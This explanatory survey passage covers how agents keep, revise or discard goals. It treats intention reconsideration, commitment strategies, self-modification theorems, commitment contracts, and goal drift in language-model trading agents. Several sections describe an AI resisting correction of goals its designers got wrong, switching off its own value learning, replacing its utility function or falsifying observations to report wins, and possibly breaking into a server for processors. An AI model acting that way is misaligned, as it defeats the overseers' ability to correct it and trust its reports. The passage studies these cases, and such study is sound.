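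In their example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order of priority. It knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with being rich or happy, so it pursues wealth and happiness and leaves the PhD goal inactive. Then it goes bankrupt and can no longer be rich. On the next pass, the PhD goal becomes active, and happiness becomes inactive because it conflicts with the PhD.

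The agent stopped pursuing happiness only because a higher-ranked goal, the PhD, came back. Happiness was still possible, and nobody had told the agent to drop it. An agent that had dropped the PhD at the start would have kept pursuing happiness. Khan and Lespérance consider the return of the PhD an advantage, because the agent always pursues the best set of goals available by its own ranking.

The agent in this logic can also drop a goal explicitly, with a more drastic effect than in GOAL. Each rank holds a single goal, which may have several parts. If the robot has "A and C" at one rank and drops C, it clears the whole rank and loses A too. Khan and Lespérance suggest using this by storing each subgoal together with its parent goal, so that dropping the parent automatically removes the subgoal. The robot then wouldn't go on buying fuel for a trip it had cancelled.

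### Replacing a goal with a weaker one

An agent that can't achieve a goal can sometimes switch to a similar one, like the truck that unloads its packages partway when it is short of fuel. Researchers call this goal transformation, and the simplest kind replaces a goal with a more general one. For example, a builder who runs out of mortar for a tower of blocks can still build the tower without it.

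The agent can make this change within the planner, if the planner's instructions include a check for mortar and an alternative for when there isn't enough. This is quick, but somebody has to write the alternative. MIDCA, an experimental agent architecture, can also make the change at a second level that monitors the first level's reasoning. When the planner returns no plan, the second level detects the failure, replaces the goal with a weaker one, and runs the planner again. This works with any planner, but it requires a failed attempt and some extra computation.

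Researchers tested MIDCA on block-building problems in 260 runs, varying the amount of mortar and the number of goals. Each block in a tower earned one point, and each mortared joint earned one more. When mortar was plentiful, agents with and without goal transformation scored equally. When it was scarce, agents that couldn't change their goals scored zero in the hardest cases, while agents that could change them still earned part of the maximum score.

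The design of the comparison favours goal transformation. A plain tower of four blocks earns 4 points out of 7, but an agent with fixed goals does not build it because it treats the mortar as a hard goal. A planner that treated each mortared joint as a soft goal could have built the plain tower without changing any goals. It might also have scored higher than that, since an agent with one piece of mortar can earn 5 points by mortaring one joint and leaving the other two dry. Transformation is more useful when nobody has assigned values to the fallback options in advance.

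### Intentions as a filter on new options

An agent that recalculates its best set of goals after every event never misses an opportunity, but it spends a lot of time recalculating. Khan and Lespérance accept that their own account has this drawback. They contrast their account with that of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that agents with limited time to think need intentions that are harder to dislodge.

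Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* summarises Bratman's theory, in which an intention is a commitment to act that affects later reasoning in two main ways. It puts pressure on the agent to find the means, so someone who intends to cook pasta on Saturday has to get the ingredients first. It also removes options from consideration, so the cook doesn't have to compare pasta with every other way of spending Saturday. Plans usually start out incomplete, and the agent fills in the details as they become relevant.

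In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA. The agent filters out new options that are incompatible with its existing plans and deliberates only about the rest. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets some incompatible options through.

Suppose someone has booked a trip to New York to see a musical, then hears that a favourite artist will be playing in Washington the same night. The override lets her compare the concert with the musical, but she may still go to New York. Cariani separates when to reopen a decision from how to revise the plan if the decision changes, which here would mean selling the ticket and cancelling the hotel.

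The override has to use less computation than full deliberation, or it would save none. It must therefore sometimes be wrong, because if a quicker test could always predict the result of deliberation, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate.

### The Little Nell problem

Commitment also requires a rule for when a goal is finished. If an agent drops a goal as soon as it believes the goal will be achieved, it may never carry out the plan that belief depends on. In the 1980s, the AI researcher Drew McDermott described an agent that finds Little Nell tied to a railway track with a train approaching. The agent forms a plan to rescue her and is confident that the plan will work, so it believes she will be safe. It therefore drops both the goal and the plan, and the train hits her.

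The agent mistakenly treats a prediction that depends on its own action as a fact that would hold without it. An agent risks this mistake when it reviews its goals against a single prediction that already assumes its plan will succeed. A planner that compares complete plans avoids the mistake because it predicts the results of continuing and stopping separately, and Nell survives only if the agent continues.

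Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed a remedy in 1990, in the form of a definition. An agent has a persistent goal $p$ if it believes that $p$ is false now, wants $p$ to be true later, and will not give up that goal until

$$\text{Bel}(p)\ \lor\ \text{Bel}(\Box \neg p)$$

that is, until it believes either that $p$ is already true or that $p$ will never be true. The rescuer's belief is that Nell will be safe at some later time, $\text{Bel}(\Diamond p)$. This meets neither condition, so the rescuer keeps the goal until she is off the track.

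Cohen and Levesque recognised that such an agent is fanatical, because it can't give up a goal that is still possible but has become pointless. They therefore also defined a version that can drop a goal for a third reason, which is that the agent no longer believes a condition the goal depends on. For example, the robot might have the goal of doing errand C only while it believes that the customer wants it done. If it learns that the customer has cancelled, it can drop C.

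The definition works only if the agent's beliefs about the present are accurate. In GOAL, each ordinary action updates the agent's beliefs, and the agent drops any goal that the new beliefs entail. If paying for a book adds the belief "book bought" but the payment failed, the agent drops the goal without having the book. Thangarajah and colleagues similarly assume that an action succeeds whenever its pre-condition holds, though they say a designer could add actions whose success the agent checks. An agent that records the expected effects of its actions as facts can thus drop a goal too early, as Nell's rescuer did.

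### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

In 1991, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described three strategies for keeping an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes that success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the corresponding goal.

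In the last case, the agent's desires have to be consistent with its beliefs, so it can't go on having a goal that it considers impossible. The strategies then differ as follows for a robot on its way to errand C:

| What the robot learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is done | stops | stops | stops |
| The road to C is gone for good | continues | stops | stops |
| C is still possible, but no longer one of its goals | continues | continues | stops |
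| The road has a 1% chance of reopening | continues | continues | continues |

De Boer and colleagues make blind commitment the default in GOAL because it is simple, and leave it to the programmer to add other reasons for dropping a goal. In practice, a GOAL agent therefore keeps pursuing an impossible goal until it executes the explicit drop action.

None of the three strategies gets the robot away from the barrier in the last row. It can leave only if something removes C from its goals, and the strategies don't specify what should. They also don't account for the resources needed to continue, which can increase while the goal stays possible and desirable.

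### How often to reconsider

An agent that stops to reconsider loses time it could spend acting, but if it doesn't reconsider, it may continue with a pointless plan. Researchers studied this trade-off in Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent moves around the grid and earns points by filling holes, which appear and disappear as it works.

Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version of Tileworld in 1991, in which the agent only had to reach a hole to score. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how much of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering. They measured effectiveness as the share of available points the agent scored. When the world changed slowly, bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, were more effective than cautious agents, which reconsidered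 after every step. The reverse was true when the world changed fast.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that an agent reviews its goal every $T$ steps, that each review takes as long as $c$ steps, and that at every step there is a small chance $\lambda$ that the goal becomes pointless. If it does, the agent wastes about $T/2$ steps on average before the next review. The time lost per step is then roughly

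$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

which is smallest when $T = \sqrt{2c/\lambda}$. If a review takes half a step, the losses are:

| Chance per step that the goal becomes pointless | Loss with a review every 5 steps | Loss with a review every 20 steps | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.106 | 0.050 | 20 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 10 steps |
| 0.02 | 0.150 | 0.225 | 7 steps |

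The bolder agent loses less than half as much as the less bold one in the slowest world, but 50% more in the fastest. If the world changes four times as fast, the agent should review its goal only twice as often. The best interval between reviews approaches zero as the loss from each review approaches zero. Cariani quotes Pollack and Ringuette's similar remark that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple.

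The calculation leaves out new opportunities and assumes that the agent discovers that a goal has become pointless only by reviewing it. An agent that can see at once when its hole has vanished doesn't need regular reviews to find that out. It can stay bold and reconsider only when something relevant happens. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that responded to particular events in this way.

In Tileworld, unlike most environments, a programmer can list the relevant events in advance. Cariani objects that existing rules for reconsideration, where they are detailed enough to use, are either too specific to one task or require too much computation. He proposes that an agent reconsider an intention whenever an incompatible option is valuable enough on some dimension that the agent can assess with almost no effort.

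For the delivery robot, the stated value of a new errand is such a dimension, because the robot can read it from the list without planning a route. Suppose the robot is on its way to A and reconsiders only for errands worth at least 8. When an errand worth 12 comes in, the robot stops to plan, finds that the detour would cost 20, and carries on to A, having wasted only the planning time. When an errand worth 3 then comes in from the house next to A, the robot ignores it, even though the detour would cost only 1 extra unit.

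Lowering the threshold to 3 would make the robot stop to plan for the second errand, but also for almost everything else. Adding a second quick test, such as straight-line distance, would work better, and Cariani's proposal allows this. Somebody still has to choose the tests and thresholds, and good choices depend on what kinds of errands the robot usually gets.

A wasted review does more harm when goals have deadlines, because they can expire while the agent is thinking. Suppose it is 11:30 and the robot has a 20-minute plan for errands B and C, which are both due by noon. The plan has a net benefit of 2. A new errand comes in, and working out whether it is worthwhile would take 15 minutes. If the robot stops to think, it can no longer reach B and C in time. Even if the new errand might bring a net benefit of 5, the robot should stop only if the chance of finding such a plan is above 40%.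 If B and C were hard goals, it shouldn't stop at all. A robot that can plan while it drives could set off towards B and C at once and turn round if the new errand proves better, as long as the detour leaves enough time and energy to reach it.

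## Discarding commitments to avoid their costs

An agent may score better by dropping a goal, even one that is achievable and worthwhile. An agent that can edit its own goals may delete one so that failing at it no longer counts. An agent with fixed goals may still drop a commitment because it has already received the benefit and only the cost remains.

### Deleting a goal to avoid failing at it

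Suppose the robot minimises its driving costs plus the penalties for skipped errands. Doing all three errands costs 15, and staying at the depot costs 20. Now suppose the robot can also delete errands from its list. If it scores its options by the list it will have afterwards, deleted errands carry no penalty, so it deletes all three and stays at the depot at a cost of 0. If it scores them by its present list, deleted errands still count as skipped. Deleting everything and staying put then still costs 20, so the robot keeps its list and does the errands.

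In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would refuse to discard its goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still works towards it, so having the goal gives the agent a reason to protect it from change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and looked for cases in which it fails.

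In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the utility function or the policy that the agent will use at the next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent can value its future in two ways:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}\Big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\Big]$$

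Here $u_t$ is the agent's current utility function, and $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have after step $k$. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that uses the formula on the left hedonistic, because it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The formula on the right describes two kinds of agent, which differ in how they predict their own future actions. An ignorant agent expects to keep following its present policy however it modifies itself, while a realistic agent predicts what its modified self will do.

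For the robot, the totals of driving costs and penalties are:

| Type of robot | Total if it keeps the errands | Total if it deletes them | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 15 | 0 | deletes them |
| Ignorant | 15 | 15 | either |
| Realistic | 15 | 20 | keeps them |

The ignorant robot predicts that it will still drive round and do the errands after deleting them, so it is indifferent to the deletion. Everitt and colleagues prove that this indifference holds for ignorant agents in general. Such an agent has no reason either to damage its own program or to avoid damaging it, so it may damage it by accident.

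They also prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that always returns 1. In their example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function. Once it does so, it has a perfect score whatever it plays. At worst, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy that score, and people may struggle to stop it.

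The hedonistic robot's behaviour depends on whether its designer scored plans by penalties or by net benefit. The two methods rank plans identically while the list of errands is fixed, but not once the robot can edit the list. A hedonistic robot that maximises net benefit has no reason to delete its errands, because doing so would lower its net benefit from 5 to 0. It would instead add the goal "robot at the depot", where it already is, give that goal a value of 1,000 and stay there.

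Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will keep acting optimally by its original utility function, however it breaks ties between equally good actions. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications, which is also true for ignorant agents. A realistic agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The designer therefore doesn't have to penalise self-modification, and a penalty might block useful changes as well as dangerous ones.

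The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and that the world doesn't respond to the modifications themselves. The second assumption excludes some ordinary reasons for changing a goal. For example, if the operator scraps any robot that has errand C on its list, even a realistic robot deletes C, because doing A alone brings 3 and being scrapped brings nothing. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that leaves its goals alone but falsifies what it observes. A realistic chess player won't rewrite its utility function, but it might rewrite the chess program to report wins.

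Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will also resist correction of goals that its designers got wrong. If the designers meant its utility function to improve as it learned about people's values, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also switch off any exploration that lowers its expected utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of revising an incomplete objective at regular intervals would then fail, because the agent would have a reason to prevent the first revision.

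### How small errors can grow

No real agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied what happens to the theorem when the agent is slightly imperfect. Some of their agents make slightly suboptimal decisions, with an error of at most $\epsilon$. Others optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge of human values, of the environment, or of how much the future should count.

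For an imperfect optimiser, the worst-case loss from step $t$ onwards, judged by the original goals, is

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

up to a constant factor. The second term is simply everything the agent could have obtained. The first grows exponentially with time, because of discounting. Suppose that at step 1 the agent considers giving itself a goal that will work well until step $t$ and then do damage $D$. At step 1 that damage counts for only $\gamma^{\,t-1}D$, so an agent that makes errors of up to $\epsilon$ may accept it even if $D$ is large. An agent that can't modify itself has to decide again at step $t$, when the damage counts in full.

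With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the agent can obtain at most 100. The bound on its loss starts at 0.01, reaches 1 at about step 460 and reaches 100 at about step 920. With heavier discounting, the bound reaches the maximum sooner. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent can lose everything by about step 67.

Errors in an agent's knowledge don't compound in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly won't change itself into something that looks worse judged by its nearly correct knowledge, so being able to modify itself doesn't increase its possible losses. But those losses can be large even without self-modification. With the same numbers, an agent with an error of 0.01 about human values can lose up to 2 out of 100, while one with the same size of error about the environment can lose up to 99.5.

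These are worst cases, and they assume an agent that can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects. Tětek and colleagues say that such agents need not do this badly. They show only that being almost perfectly rational doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its goals almost intact.

### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the goal-preservation argument. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but they deny that an agent that gives up a goal is instrumentally irrational, meaning that it fails to take the means to its ends.

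Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she'll lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She spends that day painting and doesn't press it, so she is pursuing the goal while she has it. On the second day she leaves the wall half-finished, but by then she no longer wants it blue. On Southan and colleagues' view, she never fails to pursue a goal while she has it.

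A critic in the online discussion of the paper replied that there is such a moment, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and pressing the button is necessary for that. In a similar exchange, Southan answered that an agent can judge the future by its present goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it won't have the goal when the failure occurs.

The critic seems right about the kind of planning agent described here. The robot's present list gives the errands a value that doesn't depend on whether the robot will still have the list tomorrow. If the robot ignores errands it has deleted, it is no longer scoring plans by its present goals. Southan denies that his argument is about hedonistic agents, because he claims only that an agent breaks no rule by abandoning a goal, not that it has anything to gain.

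Still, the philosophical claim and the theorem are compatible. Everitt and colleagues prove what an agent will do if it judges the whole future by its present goals, while Southan and colleagues argue that instrumental rationality doesn't force an agent to judge it that way. Another participant in the discussion expected people to build agents that keep their goals anyway, since humans roughly do so and nobody has a good design for a useful agent that doesn't. Southan found this plausible but noted that it is a claim about the systems people are likely to build, whereas Omohundro's argument was supposed to cover any superintelligence.

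### When the benefit comes before the cost

An agent that keeps all its goals may still want to escape a commitment. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay the person a million dollars the next morning if, at midnight, the person intends to drink the toxin that coming afternoon. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention. Once paid, the person is free not to drink.

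Whether the money is in the bank is settled by the afternoon, so the person will then have a good reason not to drink and none to drink. But someone who sees this at midnight doesn't really intend to drink. Deciding to form the intention then and abandon it in the morning doesn't help, because a person with that plan intends not to drink. The contract also forbids creating extra reasons to drink, such as by hiring a killer to enforce the plan, and using tricks such as hypnosis or arranging to forget the facts.

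Kavka concluded that people can't intend just anything they like. In his view, an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, much as a belief rests on evidence. Here the money gives the person a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. The person therefore can't combine a rational act, a rational intention and the correct belief that the money doesn't depend on drinking.

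Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is in a similar position but needs another person's help. His car has broken down in the desert, and the only other driver in the area would rescue him for a reward. He can't pay until he gets home, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying will only make him poorer, and he knows he never does what will be worse for him. The driver can tell from his face that he won't pay, and leaves him there.

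The robot can face the same problem. Suppose a customer credits it with the full 10 for errand A in the morning if an inspection of its program shows that it will make the trip in the afternoon. The trip costs 7, and once the robot has the credit, making the trip earns it nothing more.

| Robot's program | Morning credit | Afternoon cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the trip | 10 | 7 | 3 |
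| Drops the trip, and the inspection detects this | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops the trip, and the inspection misses this | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the inspection is right with probability $q$ for both kinds of robot, and a robot that gets no credit stays at the depot, then a robot that keeps its commitments has an expected payoff of $3q$ and one that drops them has an expected payoff of $10(1-q)$. Keeping commitments is better when $q$ is above $10/13$, or about 0.77.

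If the inspection is reliable enough, a robot that could rewrite its program beforehand would therefore add a rule to make the trip once it has been credited. This would change its policy but not its goals. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because the customer responds to the modification. Under their assumptions the ability to self-modify is harmless at best, but it is worth 3 to this robot.

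### Dropping the intention or seeing it through

On the usual view of rational choice, an agent should judge an act by what it brings about from that moment on. The robot should then drop the trip once it has the credit, and the hitchhiker should keep his money once he is home. A far-sighted agent of this kind predicts its own behaviour and plans around it, which Edward McClennen called sophisticated choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A sophisticated hitchhiker is still left in the desert, though he understands that this is because he would not pay once he got home.

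McClennen defended resolute choice as an alternative. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the outset, counting what it can gain by being an agent that will follow through. It then carries out the plan even when another act would be better from that point on. The resolute robot drives to A in the afternoon and ends the day with 3, while the sophisticated one ends with nothing.

David Gauthier reached a similar position by studying cooperation. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that people who keep agreements with others like themselves do better than people who break them whenever that benefits them, as long as others can tell the two apart. He then argued that if the disposition to keep agreements is rational, so are the acts that follow from it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that whether to carry out a plan should depend on whether making it and carrying it out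 leaves the agent better off than never having made it.

The robot's trip to A passes this test because the robot ends with 3 if it makes the trip, and would have had 0 if it had never committed to it. If a landslide raised the cost of the trip from 7 to 12 after the customer had paid, making the trip would leave the robot with −2, so it should drop the trip. Gauthier's agent is therefore less stubborn than one with blind commitment, which would drive to A however much the trip cost. The test also distinguishes promises from threats. Suppose the robot threatens to block a rival's route, at a loss to itself, unless the rival gives way. If the rival refuses, the robot shouldn't carry out the threat, because doing so would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat.

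The main objection is that by the afternoon the robot has already made the plan, and can only choose between driving to A, which costs 7, and staying put, which costs nothing. Parfit accepted that it could be rational for the hitchhiker to become someone who pays, but he didn't think this made the payment rational. Bratman, the philosopher behind IRMA, suggested asking how the agent will later view its choice. In the evening, the robot would prefer to have skipped the trip, so this test allows it to stay put.

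All sides agree on what each kind of agent earns but disagree about whether rationality applies to single acts or to whole plans. The robot's designer doesn't have to settle that question, because the designer chooses the program before the inspection, and the table shows that a program that makes the trip does better. The question is harder for an agent that has no designer and has to decide in the afternoon.

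### Paying to leave

In Kavka's story, the person's son suggests signing a binding agreement that makes it very expensive not to drink. The billionaire's contract forbids this, but most contracts don't. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) studied contracts that specify a task, the payment for it, and a penalty for each party. Either party can withdraw at any time by paying its penalty to the other. The contract isn't binding if the penalties are zero, and neither party ever withdraws if they are very high.

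Once the robot has its credit of 10, the trip to A would still cost 7 and bring no further benefit. If the penalty for abandoning the trip is 5, the robot pays it and stays at the depot. If the penalty is 8, it makes the trip. A forgo price could have the same effect, but it is only a number in the robot's own planner. Someone else collects the penalty, so the robot can't avoid it by editing its list of errands.

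The further the robot has driven towards A, the less it saves by turning back. If A is 3.5 units from the start and the robot has driven 2, completing the round trip means driving another 5 units, while turning back means driving 2. Turning back saves only 3, so a penalty of 5 is enough to keep the robot going.

A penalty high enough to guarantee the trip isn't always desirable. If the errand is worth less to the customer than the robot's cost of 7, the two are better off overall when the robot skips the trip.

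| Worth of the errand to the customer | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | robot leaves; together they are 1 better off | robot goes; they miss that gain |
| 10 | robot leaves; together they are 3 worse off | robot goes; they avoid that loss |

The penalty cancels out of these totals because one party pays it to the other, so it changes them only by changing which outcome the robot chooses. If the penalty equaled the customer's loss, the robot would leave exactly when leaving is better for the two together. But the customer may not know the loss in advance, or may exaggerate it.

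Another way to deal with changing circumstances is to list them in the contract and specify what each party must do in each case, but Sandholm and Lesser give several reasons why this often fails. The parties may not know everything that could happen, and the list can grow explosively because it has to cover combinations of events. If only one party can observe an event, it may lie about it. If the contract instead sets a penalty for leaving, each party decides for itself when leaving is worthwhile, and nobody has to verify the reason.

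Being able to discard commitments also lets agents accept work they would otherwise refuse. Suppose a robot is offered errand B, and there is a 30% chance that errand C will come in later. Doing B alone loses 1, while doing both gains 2. If the robot can't withdraw from B, accepting it has an expected value of $0.3 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.1$, so it refuses. If it can withdraw at a loss of 0.5 when C doesn't come, the expected value is $0.3 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so it accepts.

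Sandholm and Lesser prove the benefit for a case in which both sides may receive better offers. A contractor needs a task done and expects that someone else would do it for anywhere between 0 and 100. A contractee could do the task but expects another job paying anywhere between 0 and 110. On average, the contractor would pay 50 elsewhere and the contractee would earn 55, so no price for a binding contract suits both.

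Suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty for leaving of 30 for the contractor and 20 for the contractee. The contractee must announce first whether it is leaving. The contractor will leave if it finds a price below 22.5, which has a 22.5% chance of happening. The contractor then expects to pay about 45.8 instead of 50, and the contractee expects to earn about 61.7 instead of 55. Both benefit from a deal that was impossible under full commitment.

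The contractee stays unless an outside job pays more than about 87, even though it would earn more by leaving for any job that pays over 72.5, the price plus its penalty, than by carrying out the contract. It stays because the contractor may still leave, in which case the contractee collects 30 and pays nothing. If the two must decide without knowing each other's choice, each may stay in the hope that the other will leave, and they may carry out a contract that both would gain by ending.

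Agents can also leave a contract when doing so makes the two parties worse off overall. If the contractee gets an outside offer of 90, it pays 20 to leave and ends up with 70, a gain of 17.5 over the contract price. If the contractor's best alternative costs 50, the contractor gains too, because it pays 50 and collects 20. But if that alternative costs 95, the contractor is 22.5 worse off, and the two together lose 5. The contractee can't tell these cases apart because it doesn't know the contractor's alternative when it decides.

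Sandholm and Lesser prove that the expected gains can still outweigh such losses. If outside offers have suitable limits and there is some chance of a sufficiently good one, for any fully binding contract there is another, with penalties for leaving, that gives both parties more on average. Their proof assumes that both parties know how likely each offer is. An agent that can't pay a penalty to leave must either be willing to drop commitments, and lose the customers who find this out, or keep them even when everyone would be better off if it dropped them.

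### Whether capable agents have fixed goals

Almost everything above assumes that an agent has a definite set of goals and can compare its future with them. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist challenged this assumption in the post *Why Assume AGIs Will Optimize for Fixed Goals?* Many arguments about advanced AI imagine a mind that uses all its intelligence to pursue one goal and never questions that goal. People reconsider what they want as they learn, and nostalgebraist saw no reason to expect a more capable mind to stop doing so.

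*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, takes up the same question. One participant, Matt, distinguishes two meanings of "goal-directed". A system may pursue one fixed goal in every context, or it may be able to pursue goals, with the context determining which ones, if any. He thinks that high capability requires only the second and that a fixed goal is far more obviously dangerous. His opponent thinks that high capability leads to long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, and that context-dependent goals don't survive the agent's reflection.

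One test case is an AI system that can complete a six-month research project in machine learning. Matt thinks such a system might not even consider breaking into a server to get more processors. It could have learned to combine the methods that human researchers use, and know how to break into a server, without ever searching that knowledge for ways to advance its project. Similarly, a system might look ahead when it plays chess but repeat jokes it has heard without regard to how people react.

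Matt's opponent answers that a researcher constantly notices that something is missing, looks for it and uses it. A system that has learned to do this in thousands of situations would have to make a strange exception not to do it for processors. Any original six-month project would also contain more than ten steps that differ more from the system's training than acquiring processors does. Matt couldn't refute this at first, but later argued that what a system can recall depends on how it learned it. For example, some language models could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given only her name.

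Matt also proposed cases in which training changes which strategies a system considers but not its goal. For example, a system rewarded for researching in the style of one scientist might overlook good strategies that don't fit that style. His opponent objected that the system would eventually notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas, and would work to correct this as it would any other obstacle. It would have no reason to do so if the preference for the style were part of its goal. Matt expected the training to leave the goal unchanged, while his opponent thought nobody could tell in advance.

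Their dispute is partly the goal-preservation argument applied to contexts instead of times. Suppose the robot cares about errands in the morning and only about saving energy in the afternoon. A realistic robot that thinks ahead in the morning will see its afternoon self as a threat to its errands and try to remove the afternoon goal. A robot that plans only within each context won't. Whether goals that vary with context are stable therefore depends on whether the agent plans across contexts, and the opponent's argument about research is a reason to think it would. But variation alone doesn't show that an agent lacks a fixed goal. Rustagi and colleagues' warehouse robot follows a single fixed ranking of contexts even though its priorities change from one place to the next.

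In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo suggests that an agent's goal may be more like a model of the world as the agent wants it to be than a utility function, which scores every possible outcome. A utility function can score any world, but usually only by fairly simple features. An architect with a cathedral in mind has a rich idea of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to say how much worse one flawed cathedral would be than another. Ngo compares such an agent to a rocket that corrects its course towards a target without working out how bad each possible miss would be.

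Such an agent could not readily answer many of the questions in a net-benefit problem. It could tell that it was getting further from the cathedral, but not necessarily how much cheaper the stone would have to be to justify a lower tower. Ngo accepts that this kind of steering works best near the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company is far from that goal, and has to choose among plans by their chances of success. Ngo suggests that the standards for such choices come from people's ideas of who they are, which they continually act to maintain. An agent would then have a reason to keep a commitment, regardless of its remaining benefits, because giving it up would conflict with the agent's identity.

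Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and readers asked where these identities come from and why a person prefers one to another. One reply was that new identities fit earlier ones, and that the earliest grow out of what the brain's chemistry rewarded. Another reader described decision transformers, which are trained to predict actions and then produce the ones that would be likely if a chosen result were going to occur. They work fairly well without a utility function, but they don't reliably choose the action most likely to bring about the result, partly because they predict that their own later actions will be as poor as those in their training data.

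Another reader thought that a utility function could sometimes be extracted from a goal-model for a limited set of choices. The results of Everitt and colleagues might then hold for an agent's everyday decisions but fail in unfamiliar situations, such as when the agent discovers that something it cared about doesn't exist. The reader thought a goal-model would work better in those situations, because it records how the agent's aims fit together and so gives the agent something to rebuild them from.

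## Goal loss in language-model agents

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn one into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as an order to sell shares, and other software carries it out. The result then joins the text that the model reads before its next step. Developers call this text the context and measure its length in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

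A language-model agent's goal is usually a few sentences in the system prompt, a part of the context that the developer writes. A planner stores a value for each errand and a BDI agent records each goal's state, but a language-model agent may have only these sentences and the tendencies it acquired in training, such as helping whoever is writing to it. The goal's influence on the next action depends on the rest of the context, and nobody sets that influence directly. The goal can therefore lose influence while its full text remains in the context, without any step that removes, suspends or down-weights it.

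Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given without being told to. The agent may have forgotten the goal, meaning the goal's text is gone or no longer affects what the agent does. It may still take the goal into account but now rank something else higher. Or it may be giving up the goal to avoid the drawbacks of pursuing it.

Suppose the delivery robot ran on a language model and stopped doing errand C. If it had forgotten the errand, restating it should get the robot to resume. If it was avoiding the time or energy the trip took, an easier trip should have the same effect. If neither worked and the robot could still describe the errand, a change of priorities would be more likely. These tests can mislead, because restating a goal may also make it seem more important to the robot.

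### A competing goal in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund, buying and selling shares each quarter. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The shares fell into two groups, one for each goal. News stories and emails from unhappy stakeholders pressed the agent towards the other goal without directly telling it to switch. The four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) are now obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

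The score for drift through action compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into the right shares in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. The maximum score is 1. Each figure is an average over 20 pairs of runs.

When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. Drift fell significantly in every case when agents were told to pursue only their own goal and completely ignore the other. This stronger prompt in effect gives the goal strict priority. The weaker one leaves the agent free to weigh the goal against what stakeholders want, so some of the drift may have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. But the stronger prompt also repeated the goal, which would also help an agent that tends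 to forget it.

In a second test, the prompt instructed agents to pursue profit first, as a means to their real goal of cutting emissions. Once the fund reached a certain size, they were to return to that goal and sell their high-emission shares. Arike and colleagues scored drift through inaction by the proportion of the portfolio still in high-emission companies at the end, compared with the baseline.

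Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Without outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares, but it sold fewer of the wrong ones the longer it had spent pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because one is a share of the money available to invest and the other is a share of the whole portfolio.

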